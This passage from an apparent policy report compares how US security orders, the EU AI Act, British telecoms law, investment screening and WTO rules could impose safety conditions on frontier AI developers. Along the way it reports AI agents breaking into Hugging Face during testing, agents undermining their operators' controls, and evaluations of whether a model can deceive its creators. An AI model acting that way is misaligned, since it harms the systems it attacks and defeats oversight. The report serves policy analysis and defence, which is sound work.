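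The order he signed on 2 June, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds government agencies. They must develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a framework under which developers may do three things:

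- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer breaks no rule by declining to take part, or by taking part and releasing a model despite an alarming result. A company that wants federal contracts may feel less free to do either, but the order's text does not create that pressure.

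The export order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, was compulsory, and the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, notes that it came before the new testing process could have begun. Washington therefore had voluntary testing and compulsory restrictions, with no published rule connecting them. A sound safety regime would connect them, so that a bad test result led to a known consequence.

The White House had finished the framework by early August but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

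In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist defended the secrecy. He argued that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on coming capabilities, an advantage it would want to keep private if it bears on cyber operations. He also doubted that anyone could certify a model as safe. This is a fair defence of secrecy in an intelligence programme but a weak one for a safety condition, because a buyer or a foreign regulator cannot rely on a test without knowing whether the model underwent it.

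### Which risks a security mandate covers

The main objection to using security law to impose safety conditions is that it works only for those that resemble security conditions. This is roughly true on the evidence so far, although more safety conditions fit that description than one might expect.

| Risk from a model | Treatment under security mandates |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Both institutes test for it, and the June order uses it to decide which models are covered |
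| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Part of both institutes' work, but not of the June order's definition |
| Safeguards that users can get around | CAISI looks for weaknesses, and developers can repair them |
| Agents that act without instruction | The British institute warns of loss of control; American agencies offer voluntary guidance on incidents |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Within the British institute's stated priorities |
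| Bias and discrimination | Outside the British institute's focus since 2025 |
| Bad medical advice and harmful companion apps | Outside, unless the harm grows large enough to threaten public order |

The June order is the narrowest of these arrangements. A model with exceptional knowledge of biology and average hacking skills would not qualify as a covered frontier model, however much it could help someone make a weapon.

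CAISI's own work reaches further into ordinary safety. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models did not. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. The test was designed for national security reasons, but it exposed a general flaw in how models decide when to help.

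Cybersecurity guidance also covers loss of control. In autumn 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps such as watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The agencies adapted the practices from established methods for handling computer break-ins.

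The borrowed method, incident response, is limited because it begins only when somebody notices that an agent has done something it should not have. A model that misleads the people who check its work may go unnoticed, and finding that tendency takes a test designed for it. ASPI's digest cites one such test by the Chinese consultancy Concordia AI, which found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model had "limited ability" to deceive its creators, but DeepSeek had commissioned the evaluation.

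Other regulators can cover some of what security bodies leave out. The FTC has said it will act against companies whose automated decisions discriminate, according to the Institute for Law and AI's study. ASPI reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harms, was investigating the companion app Talkie in late 2026, and that Britain's competition authority had persuaded Meta to make the terms for its AI agent fairer to consumers. A government could reasonably divide the work this way. But these regulators usually step in after a product is on sale, and the American testing agreements don't give them the early access to models that CAISI has.

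## The view that safety duties should bind every developer, whatever its nationality

A third group would write safety duties into ordinary law, because consumer regulators usually see a model late and security bodies look at only some of its dangers. The duties would be nationality-neutral, applying to every firm of a given kind wherever its owners are. Any developer that is large or has powerful models would have to test its models and report serious incidents. The government would keep its security powers for firms from states it distrusts.

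The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that a model's danger does not depend on its owner's nationality. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) describes how more than 700 OpenAI agents worked together during testing to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, which like OpenAI is an American company, reported similar events.

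A developer's nationality affects how far a regulator can trust its reports. Its home government could order it to conceal an incident, or to give evaluators a safer model than the one customers get. Supporters of neutral duties can accept this and still ask every developer for the same test results, but check some developers' results more closely. Tax offices similarly charge everyone the same rates but audit some people more often.

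### Which developers to cover

A law that ignores nationality needs another criterion for sorting developers. Revenue is easy to check, and large companies can afford to comply, but a revenue threshold could miss a small laboratory that trains a dangerous model and publishes its weights. A capability test measures the danger most directly, but nobody can apply it before training. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, uses both revenue and training compute. It places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year.

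The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a first measure of a model's capabilities and lets officials correct for its imprecision. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online text, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example could do that much computation in about four days. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as methods improve. An efficient developer therefore cannot count on avoiding designation by using less compute.

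Models in this class are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Article 55* of the Act gives their developers four duties on top of those for other general-purpose models:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU, including risks that come from developing the model;
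- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A risk is systemic if it arises from the abilities of the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. Possible harms include damage to public health, public security and fundamental rights. Large-scale discrimination could in principle qualify, but a chatbot's bad advice to a single patient would not.

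Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has argued that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Under the Act, the company makes that decision without needing permission, and the Commission can intervene afterwards.

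### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office normally starts by asking a company for information. Under *Article 92* (European Commission online text), the office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the EU market. *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

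The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. The developer may challenge an expert's independence, and it gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

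So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, received requests about safety. The Commission also sent them guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model, because she thought the newest models had become hard to assess.

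On 11 September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. This was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By November every company had answered the August requests, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed.

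Virkkunen admitted that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press. She added that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Even with a duty to report, developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so the regulator also needs to know whether they are monitoring their agents properly.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, which is not many to check ten or so developers that keep releasing new models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify those declarations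 and to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. In late November the Commission was still gathering information, and it is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine changes how developers build or release models.

The Act is also unclear about what happens before release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers, places research and prototyping before release outside the Act, yet Article 55 tells developers to assess risks that stem from development. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo 2026) treats the Act's coverage of models that a company uses only in-house as an open question. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for half a year before releasing it. California's law is clearer, since it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from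 internal use. Another host could let a company sell its models only if it reports incidents involving any of them, including unreleased ones.

### The national security exemption

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives as one reason that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

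The Act's exemption depends on how people use a system, so a developer that sells a model to both an intelligence agency and the public still has to evaluate it. The developer also cannot skip tests for hacking ability by arguing that hacking is a matter for intelligence agencies, because the definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security.

The line between public security and national security is harder to draw. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points out that the EU's highest court defines the two by much the same interests and separates them mainly by how serious and immediate the threat is. A developer can hardly judge the threat before selling a product. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exemption to cover activities such as border management. But a system used for both national security and policing has to comply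 with the Act, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies would profit from building separate systems for national security.

This division leaves the AI Office without authority over some of the most dangerous uses of AI, including military ones. Under it, the office can act against a developer over the risks of its model but has no mandate to exclude a developer merely because a hostile government might exploit the company. Each member state has to make that decision under its own law. A country outside the EU can give both jobs to its own government, as Britain did for telephone networks in a single statute.

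### Two kinds of rule in one British law

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires every provider of a public network or service in Britain to identify the risks of a security compromise, reduce them and prepare for compromises that still occur. A compromise includes unauthorised access and anything that damages a network's availability or performance, so a careless software update can cause one, as can a spy. Regulations and a code of practice set out the detailed measures, and expectations vary with the provider's turnover. Ofcom, the communications regulator, checks compliance and can fine providers up to 10% of turnover.

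An outage in December 2018 shows why safety duties should not depend on a developer's nationality. An expired certificate in software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson cut off mobile data for up to 32 million users of Britain's O2 network and of smaller companies that relied on it. Nobody considered Sweden a security threat, and a ban on Chinese equipment would not have prevented the failure.

The same Act lets a minister designate a vendor and direct network operators to restrict or stop using its products. The minister must consider the direction necessary for national security and proportionate, and may take into account the vendor's ownership and country of origin. In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and directed 35 operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It did not have to show that any operator had broken its general duties. The government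 feared what Beijing might make Huawei do later, which no one could determine by inspecting its current equipment.

Britain needed both the general duties and the power over vendors. Without the power over vendors, each phone company would have had to judge China's intentions itself, with far less information than the intelligence services have. The general duties were needed because the government could otherwise have done little about a badly run British network built with Swedish equipment.

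The two parts also assign different kinds of decision to different bodies. Ofcom supervises the general duties under a published code, while the minister decides about vendors and can keep parts of a direction secret. A similar division would answer much of Hurel's objection to secret criteria in AI policy, because a government could be discreet about a company it distrusts without hiding the safety standard that every company has to meet.

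An AI law on the same pattern would apply the safety official's list to every developer above a threshold and give a minister a separate power over named firms. The foreign company in the data centre example would have to satisfy both officials, while a local family's company would normally deal only with the safety official. However, the British precedent supports only the legal structure, because telecoms engineers know fairly well what a secure network requires, but nobody knows as much about what makes a frontier model safe.

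### Can a middle-sized country bind a foreign developer?

The EU can threaten to exclude a company from a market of about 450 million people. A country of 25 million has much less to bargain with, and a developer that dislikes its rules could withhold its newest models. The country's businesses would then complain to the government.

A smaller host can lower that risk by asking developers for things they already produce. A company that has evaluated a model for the EU can send the results to another government with little extra work, and it would lose more by leaving the market. The weakness is that the host depends on the EU to keep its law in force and to choose good tests.

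The British Act offers another method. Both its general duties and its vendor directions bind companies that operate in Britain, so the government could force Huawei out of 5G networks without giving Huawei any orders. A host country could likewise require its hospitals, banks and cloud companies to use only models whose developers meet the safety duties, though this would not stop someone from downloading a model's weights at home.

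With these methods, a middle-sized country can probably get test results, incident reports and some protection for its own users. It is unlikely to get a developer to delay a release worldwide or train its model differently. In its 2026 proposals, Australia mostly asks for things in the first, more achievable group.

### Would a neutral rule fall only on American firms?

A rule based on capability will affect American companies most, and the US government already objects to foreign digital rules with that effect. The Commission sent its November questions to only two companies, both American.

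Those two companies had disclosed the incidents, however, and the August requests had also gone to Chinese developers. An unequal effect is suspicious if the threshold exempts a comparable domestic firm, or if the regulator ignores similar conduct by others. California's law also weakens the complaint, since it imposes comparable duties on American developers. Still, Virkkunen has said that Europe should develop its own models faster to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones. Critics will reasonably watch how strictly her officials treat a European developer that trains an equally powerful model.

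In practice, enforcement may also be uneven, because a company with offices and paying customers in Europe has a lot to lose from a fine, while a developer that publishes its weights from abroad and has no European business can ignore one. The companies that cooperate would then bear most of the burden. A power to direct local operators, like the British one, would help if a government could also use it against developers that refuse to comply with safety duties. The British power can't be used for this because it requires a national security reason.

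### How slow is new law?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The EU's legislators reached an informal agreement in December 2023 and published the Act in July 2024, according to European Sources Online. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models came two years later. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. The Council of the European Union blames the later dates on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

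The rules for general-purpose models moved faster. Legislators added them during the negotiations that followed the 2021 proposal, and the postponement did not apply to them. Developers could follow a code of practice while they waited for formal standards. A country that writes a short law on frontier models, without also regulating recruitment software and toys, could reasonably hope to finish sooner than the EU did.

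New security law can be slow as well. A British government review called for a stronger telecoms security framework in July 2019, and ministers announced a year later that Huawei would have to leave the 5G networks. They had no statutory power to order this until the Telecommunications (Security) Act passed in November 2021, and they issued the directions eleven months later. Using security law saves time only when the powers already exist and fit the problem.

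A government could use those powers, along with voluntary testing, while it prepares a neutral law. But ministers might get used to the temporary arrangement and lose interest in replacing it. An expiry date would force them to go back to parliament, which could then decide whether to turn the arrangement into published duties for every developer.

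## Whether national security and trade law allow conditions on model behaviour

A government that wants to use its existing powers for AI safety needs a law that covers the project and permits the condition. Investment laws usually apply only after a particular event, such as the purchase of a company, and let ministers impose only conditions that address a particular kind of risk. Trade agreements also limit how differently the government may treat foreign and domestic firms.

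To compare these laws, suppose the host of the 100-megawatt data centre wants the company to promise not to carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP there unless outside evaluators test the model during the run and again before anyone uses it. This is a safety condition, but the host has no general law on frontier models yet, so its lawyers look for a security law that would let the host demand the promise now.

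### The United States: what a foreign buyer might do

The statute behind CFIUS, which many other countries took as a model, applies to transactions. According to the text on the American government's GovInfo site, it covers mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreigner control of an American business. It also covers some smaller investments in businesses that run critical infrastructure, develop critical technologies or hold sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. It covers purchases and leases of land mainly at ports and near military bases or other sensitive government sites.

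A company that builds on bare land (a greenfield investment) has not bought an American business. In most of the country, CFIUS therefore could not impose the test condition on the example data centre, however dangerous the planned model was.

Suppose instead that the company buys an American firm that already runs a data centre. CFIUS could review the purchase, but any condition would have to address a risk that the purchase creates. Only the president can block a deal, and to do so he would need credible evidence that the foreign investor "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* record that Congress widened this test in 2018. It used to cover only foreigners who exercised control and now covers any foreign person who would acquire an interest in the business,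 but the evidence must still be about what that person might do.

Officials could argue that training a powerful model without tests is an action of this kind. They would have a fair case if the previous owner only rented out machines and the buyer plans to train models on them, because the purchase would change what happens at the site. If the previous owner was already training models without outside tests, the danger existed before the purchase.

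Officials would find it easier to argue that the buyer's home government might get hold of the finished model. But outside evaluation does little to reduce that risk, since a model that passes every test may be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service. A ban on large training runs, or on moving the weights abroad, would address the risk much better than the test condition.

Monitoring would be less of a problem. CFIUS says the Treasury assigns each agreement to a member agency with a substantive interest in the deal. The Commerce Department is a member, and its AI centre already evaluates frontier models.

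### Britain: land, ideas and proportionality

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies when somebody gains control of an organisation or an asset. Assets include land, as well as ideas or information with economic value, such as source code and algorithms. In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Because land is an asset, buying a site for the example data centre could be enough for a review. The Act also covers British buyers, so it depends less on the buyer's nationality than the American statute does.

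According to K2 Integrity, a consultancy, ministers must weigh three risks before they call in a deal. Target risk concerns the business or asset, trigger event risk concerns the kind of control the buyer gains, and acquirer risk concerns the buyer. A safety official would care most about target risk, since a site with enough chips to train a frontier model can be dangerous whoever owns it.

To impose conditions, a minister must conclude that the deal has probably created a risk to national security, or would do so if it went ahead. The minister must also reasonably consider the conditions necessary and proportionate for dealing with that risk. The Act does not define national security. The testing condition would have a good chance if the minister could show that the site was likely to produce a model capable of breaking into the computer systems of hospitals or power stations. It would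 also seem moderate compared with a complete ban on training. The minister could hardly use the Act over a model whose main danger was bad medical advice.

Timing is a weakness, because ministers usually cannot reopen a deal they have cleared unless somebody gave them false or misleading information. If the company decides two years later to train a far larger model in the same building, it has not acquired anything new for ministers to review.

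### Canada: new businesses as well as purchases

The national security part of the Investment Canada Act closes the greenfield gap by covering foreigners who set up new businesses in Canada as well as those who buy existing ones. It also covers smaller stakes in companies with operations there. If the cabinet finds that an investment would injure national security, it may take any measures it considers "advisable to protect national security", including blocking the investment, attaching conditions or ordering a sale. Amendments in 2024 also let the responsible minister settle a case by accepting binding promises from the investor.

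"Advisable" is a much looser standard than "necessary and proportionate", so the test condition would be easier to justify in Canada than in Britain. The cabinet would still have to identify an injury to national security, and a general wish for safer AI would not be enough.

The TikTok case shows another limit. In November 2024 the cabinet ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian business, but Canadians could go on using the app because the review and the order concerned the company's investment in Canada. The settlement of March 2026 followed a further review. A condition on a company's data centre would likewise not cover any model that the company trained abroad and offered to Canadians online.

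### Australia's two laws

Australia's Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975 contains two tests for foreign investments. For many investments, the Treasurer decides whether the investment would be contrary to the national interest, which the Act does not define. Under government policy, the national interest includes national security, competition, tax, effects on the economy and the community, and the character of the investor. For some others, such as starting a "national security business" that would not otherwise need approval, the Treasurer may consider only national security.

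How the company acquires its site may decide which test applies. A foreign company generally needs approval to buy vacant commercial land at any price, and the national interest test covers that purchase. Of the laws discussed here, this one is the most likely to allow the test condition. The Treasurer must be satisfied that a condition is necessary to keep the investment from being contrary to the national interest, but the harm need not involve a foreign state or threaten national security.

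Treasurers have long used this power for matters that have little to do with espionage. Standard tax conditions, for example, require some investors to comply with Australian tax law and give information to the tax office. If a Treasurer can require a company to disclose tax information as a condition of approval, he could plausibly require it to give evaluators access to a model. But this would be a new use of the power, and it would bind only foreign investors, so an Australian investor could build the same data centre and train the same model without accepting the condition.

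The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 avoids that problem because it applies to assets regardless of who owns them. A data centre qualifies if its operator uses it wholly or primarily to store or process data for governments, or to handle business-critical data for other critical infrastructure. The example site would serve public agencies, but it might fall outside the definition if most of its chips were used to train models.

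A company responsible for such a site must have a risk management programme. It must identify hazards that could harm the site's availability, integrity or reliability, or expose the information held there, and reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. These hazards would include a flood, a disloyal engineer or an AI agent that broke in. The requirement fits badly when a model trained at the site attacks a hospital elsewhere, because the data centre itself still works normally.

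Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with catastrophic risks, pointed to this double role in its evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in 2024. Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package* warns that critical infrastructure could be a source of AI risks as well as a victim of them, for example if somebody misused the cloud computers that run a model. The charity wanted the government to use its existing risk management powers against national security risks from AI. It also proposed three changes to the package:

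- extend the definition of data storage and processing assets to cover AI systems, models and related infrastructure;
- clarify the "serious deficiencies" in a risk programme that would let officials intervene, so that they included AI risks that are hard to foresee;
- mention "AI crises" in the official explanation of the law, beside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires.

The first proposal would remove doubts about whether a training site counts, but it would not by itself let officials impose the test condition, because operators' duty to manage risks would still concern harm to the asset. Parliament would also have to make operators responsible for serious harm their assets cause to others. The law it passed in November 2024 strengthened the government's powers over deficient risk programmes but did not add AI models to the definition.

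The 2018 Act also lets the Home Affairs minister direct a company to do or stop doing something, which could in theory include not training a model without evaluation. But the minister first needs an adverse security assessment of the company from ASIO, must have tried to negotiate in good faith, and must be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. "Security" has the same meaning as in ASIO's statute, where it chiefly covers threats such as espionage, sabotage, political violence and foreign interference. It would therefore be unusual for ASIO to make such an assessment of a developer that was careless but not controlled by a foreign power.

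### How long a condition lasts and who can challenge it

A condition on training has to keep up with the technology, because better methods may make 10²⁶ FLOP the wrong threshold.

| Law | Does it cover the new data centre? | How long a condition lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute on CFIUS | Only on sensitive land | Until the agencies end it; they must review it periodically | A federal appeals court in Washington, but not the president's own findings |
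| UK National Security and Investment Act | Yes, if the company acquires the land | Until ministers revoke it; they must keep it under review and can vary it | The High Court, normally on a claim made within 28 days |
| Investment Canada Act | Yes, as a new business | As long as the order or undertaking provides | The Federal Court |
| Australian foreign investment law | Yes, if the company buys vacant land | Until the company has met it or the Treasurer changes it | The courts, for legal error only |
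| Australian critical infrastructure law | Only if the site mainly serves governments or other critical infrastructure | Duties last as long as the asset qualifies | The courts; a tribunal can review ASIO's assessment |

American policy has recently moved against lasting conditions. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 on investment policy favoured concrete steps that companies can finish in a specific time, and criticised perpetual compliance duties. A requirement to test every large training run would be a perpetual duty, because it would last as long as the company kept training.

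Courts mostly protect fair procedure and leave the judgement about risk to the government. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to give up four wind-farm businesses with sites in and near military airspace. Abdelhady recounts in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* that the appeals court rejected the government's argument that judges could not hear the case. The court held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but it left the president's security finding in place. In Britain, the High Court in 2024 upheld an order that made the investment group LetterOne sell a regional broadband company because LetterOne's owners had links with Russia.

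A developer challenging the test condition would therefore do better to argue that the law did not cover it than that the danger was small. This judicial deference is convenient for safety officials, but it has a drawback for them too, because no judge would assess whether the evaluations were any good.

### What the security exceptions in trade law cover

A condition can comply with the host country's statutes and still violate its trade agreements. Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a company that objects would have to persuade its home government to bring one.

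Running computers for customers and answering prompts online are both services, so the main treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A WTO member must treat services and suppliers from each member at least as well as those from any other country. In sectors where it has made commitments, it must also treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own. Many members have made commitments on computer services, although some, including Australia and Canada, listed investment screening as a limit on those commitments. A host that imposed the test condition through investment screening would burden only foreign owners, and these rules are meant to prevent that kind of difference in treatment.

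The host could then rely on the security exception in Article XIV bis of GATS, which closely follows Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the older agreement covering goods. Both articles let a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

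Governments long disagreed about whether a member could decide for itself that the exception applied. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel ruled on this for the first time. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries, and Russia had invoked Article XXI. The panel's reasoning had three steps:

- A panel decides objectively whether there was an emergency in international relations, which can mean armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
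- The member decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough for a panel to follow. It has to explain more when the emergency is further from war.
- The member also decides what is necessary, as long as its measures are not implausible as protection for those interests.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine plainly amounted to an emergency. A 2020 case against Saudi Arabia confirmed that a state can fail the plausibility test. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could cut off dealings with Qatari companies during a diplomatic crisis, but it found no connection between that aim and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

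A security condition on a company whose home state is in serious military tension with the host would probably pass. The test condition would be harder to defend if the company came from an ally, because the host could not point to any emergency between the two countries. The danger of AI itself might count as an emergency if a wave of AI-run attacks hit several countries, because the panel referred to general instability. The ordinary worry that an untested model may be dangerous almost certainly would not count.

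Enforcement is weak, however. The United States maintains that each member is the sole judge of its own security. When panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it blocked the rulings from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019. More recent agreements also give governments more discretion. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain, and the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) have security exceptions for measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, without a list of qualifying emergencies.

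### Whether safety conditions must treat everyone alike

A safety condition fits more naturally under the general exceptions, in Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of GATS. The GATS version covers measures necessary to maintain public order, to protect human life and health, or to enforce laws on matters such as privacy and safety, if those laws are consistent with the agreement. The host has to show that the measure is necessary, and a panel will check, but there does not need to be an emergency. The host also may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where like conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

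*US – Gambling* (2005) shows that a law with a sound aim can still fail that last requirement. Antigua challenged American laws against online betting. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to foreign and domestic companies, because another law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A host country that made foreign developers test their models but exempted its own would invite the same complaint.

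Roughly speaking, the treaties allow a security condition to discriminate by nationality but require a safety condition to be even-handed. Under WTO rules, however, a security condition aimed at one nationality still needs a military connection or an emergency, so a host cannot justify discriminating against developers from friendly countries merely by calling the condition a security measure.

A safety condition may also treat companies differently if they differ in ways relevant to safety. A host could therefore check test results more closely when a developer's home government might interfere with them. The host would need evidence about the home country's laws and practice, and it should apply the same reasoning to any other country with similar laws.

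A rule that never mentions nationality can still discriminate in its effects. If a host country set a training threshold just above its own companies' largest model, with no technical reason for the figure, every covered developer would be foreign. A panel could then conclude that the rule had shifted competition in favour of local firms. A threshold is much easier to defend if it has a published technical justification and would apply to local developers as soon as their models reached it.

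Investment screening is therefore an awkward way to impose the test condition, even when the statute is broad enough to allow it. A host that used screening as a stopgap could improve its position by getting the same promise from domestic operators, for instance when they apply for government contracts.

### Source code and model weights

Trade agreements have also begun to protect software from inspection. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP bars governments from demanding source code (the instructions programmers write) as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software. Article 19.16 of the USMCA contains a similar ban that also covers algorithms expressed in the source code.

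Evaluators who send prompts to a model and study its replies need no source code, so neither clause prevents the most common tests. Deeper tests may require the model's weights, which probably do not count as source code because no programmer writes them, though no trade panel has ruled on this. A demand for the program that trains the model would come much closer to what the clauses prohibit.

The CPTPP and USMCA both leave room for regulators. The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It also lets a government require changes to source code to make the software comply with lawful regulations. The USMCA clause lets a regulator obtain source code or an algorithm for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Canada could use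 this to examine an American model after an incident. If it routinely demanded the code of every new model, the United States might object that the demands were not tied to a specific investigation or proceeding. Both agreements also apply general exceptions like those in GATS.

The CPTPP's source-code clause protects only software whose owner comes from another member country. The United States and China are not members, so most frontier developers cannot rely on it against Australia unless they hold their software through a company in a member country such as Singapore. Australia's 2005 free trade agreement with the United States has no source-code clause. For a middle-sized host country that wants to evaluate models, discrimination is therefore likely to be a bigger legal problem than access to code.

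### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

The American order on two of Anthropic's models is the clearest case so far of a government using compulsory security law because of what a model can do. The order restricted exports rather than a foreign firm, but it raised the same problem of applying an old statute to a new danger.

Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had earlier used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia received another about chips for China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License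 to model* (2026).

The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

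Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce had planned controls on model weights before, but Mayer Brown thought this might be the first time it had treated a model itself as controlled technology. Anthropic's foreign customers did not receive any weights. They sent prompts to a model on the company's servers, and BIS had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians.

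The order also had defenders. Lawfare said it had "at least a facially plausible" legal framework, since export rules already covered intangible technology shown to foreigners inside the United States. The models' reported hacking capabilities also made foreign intelligence services an obvious concern.

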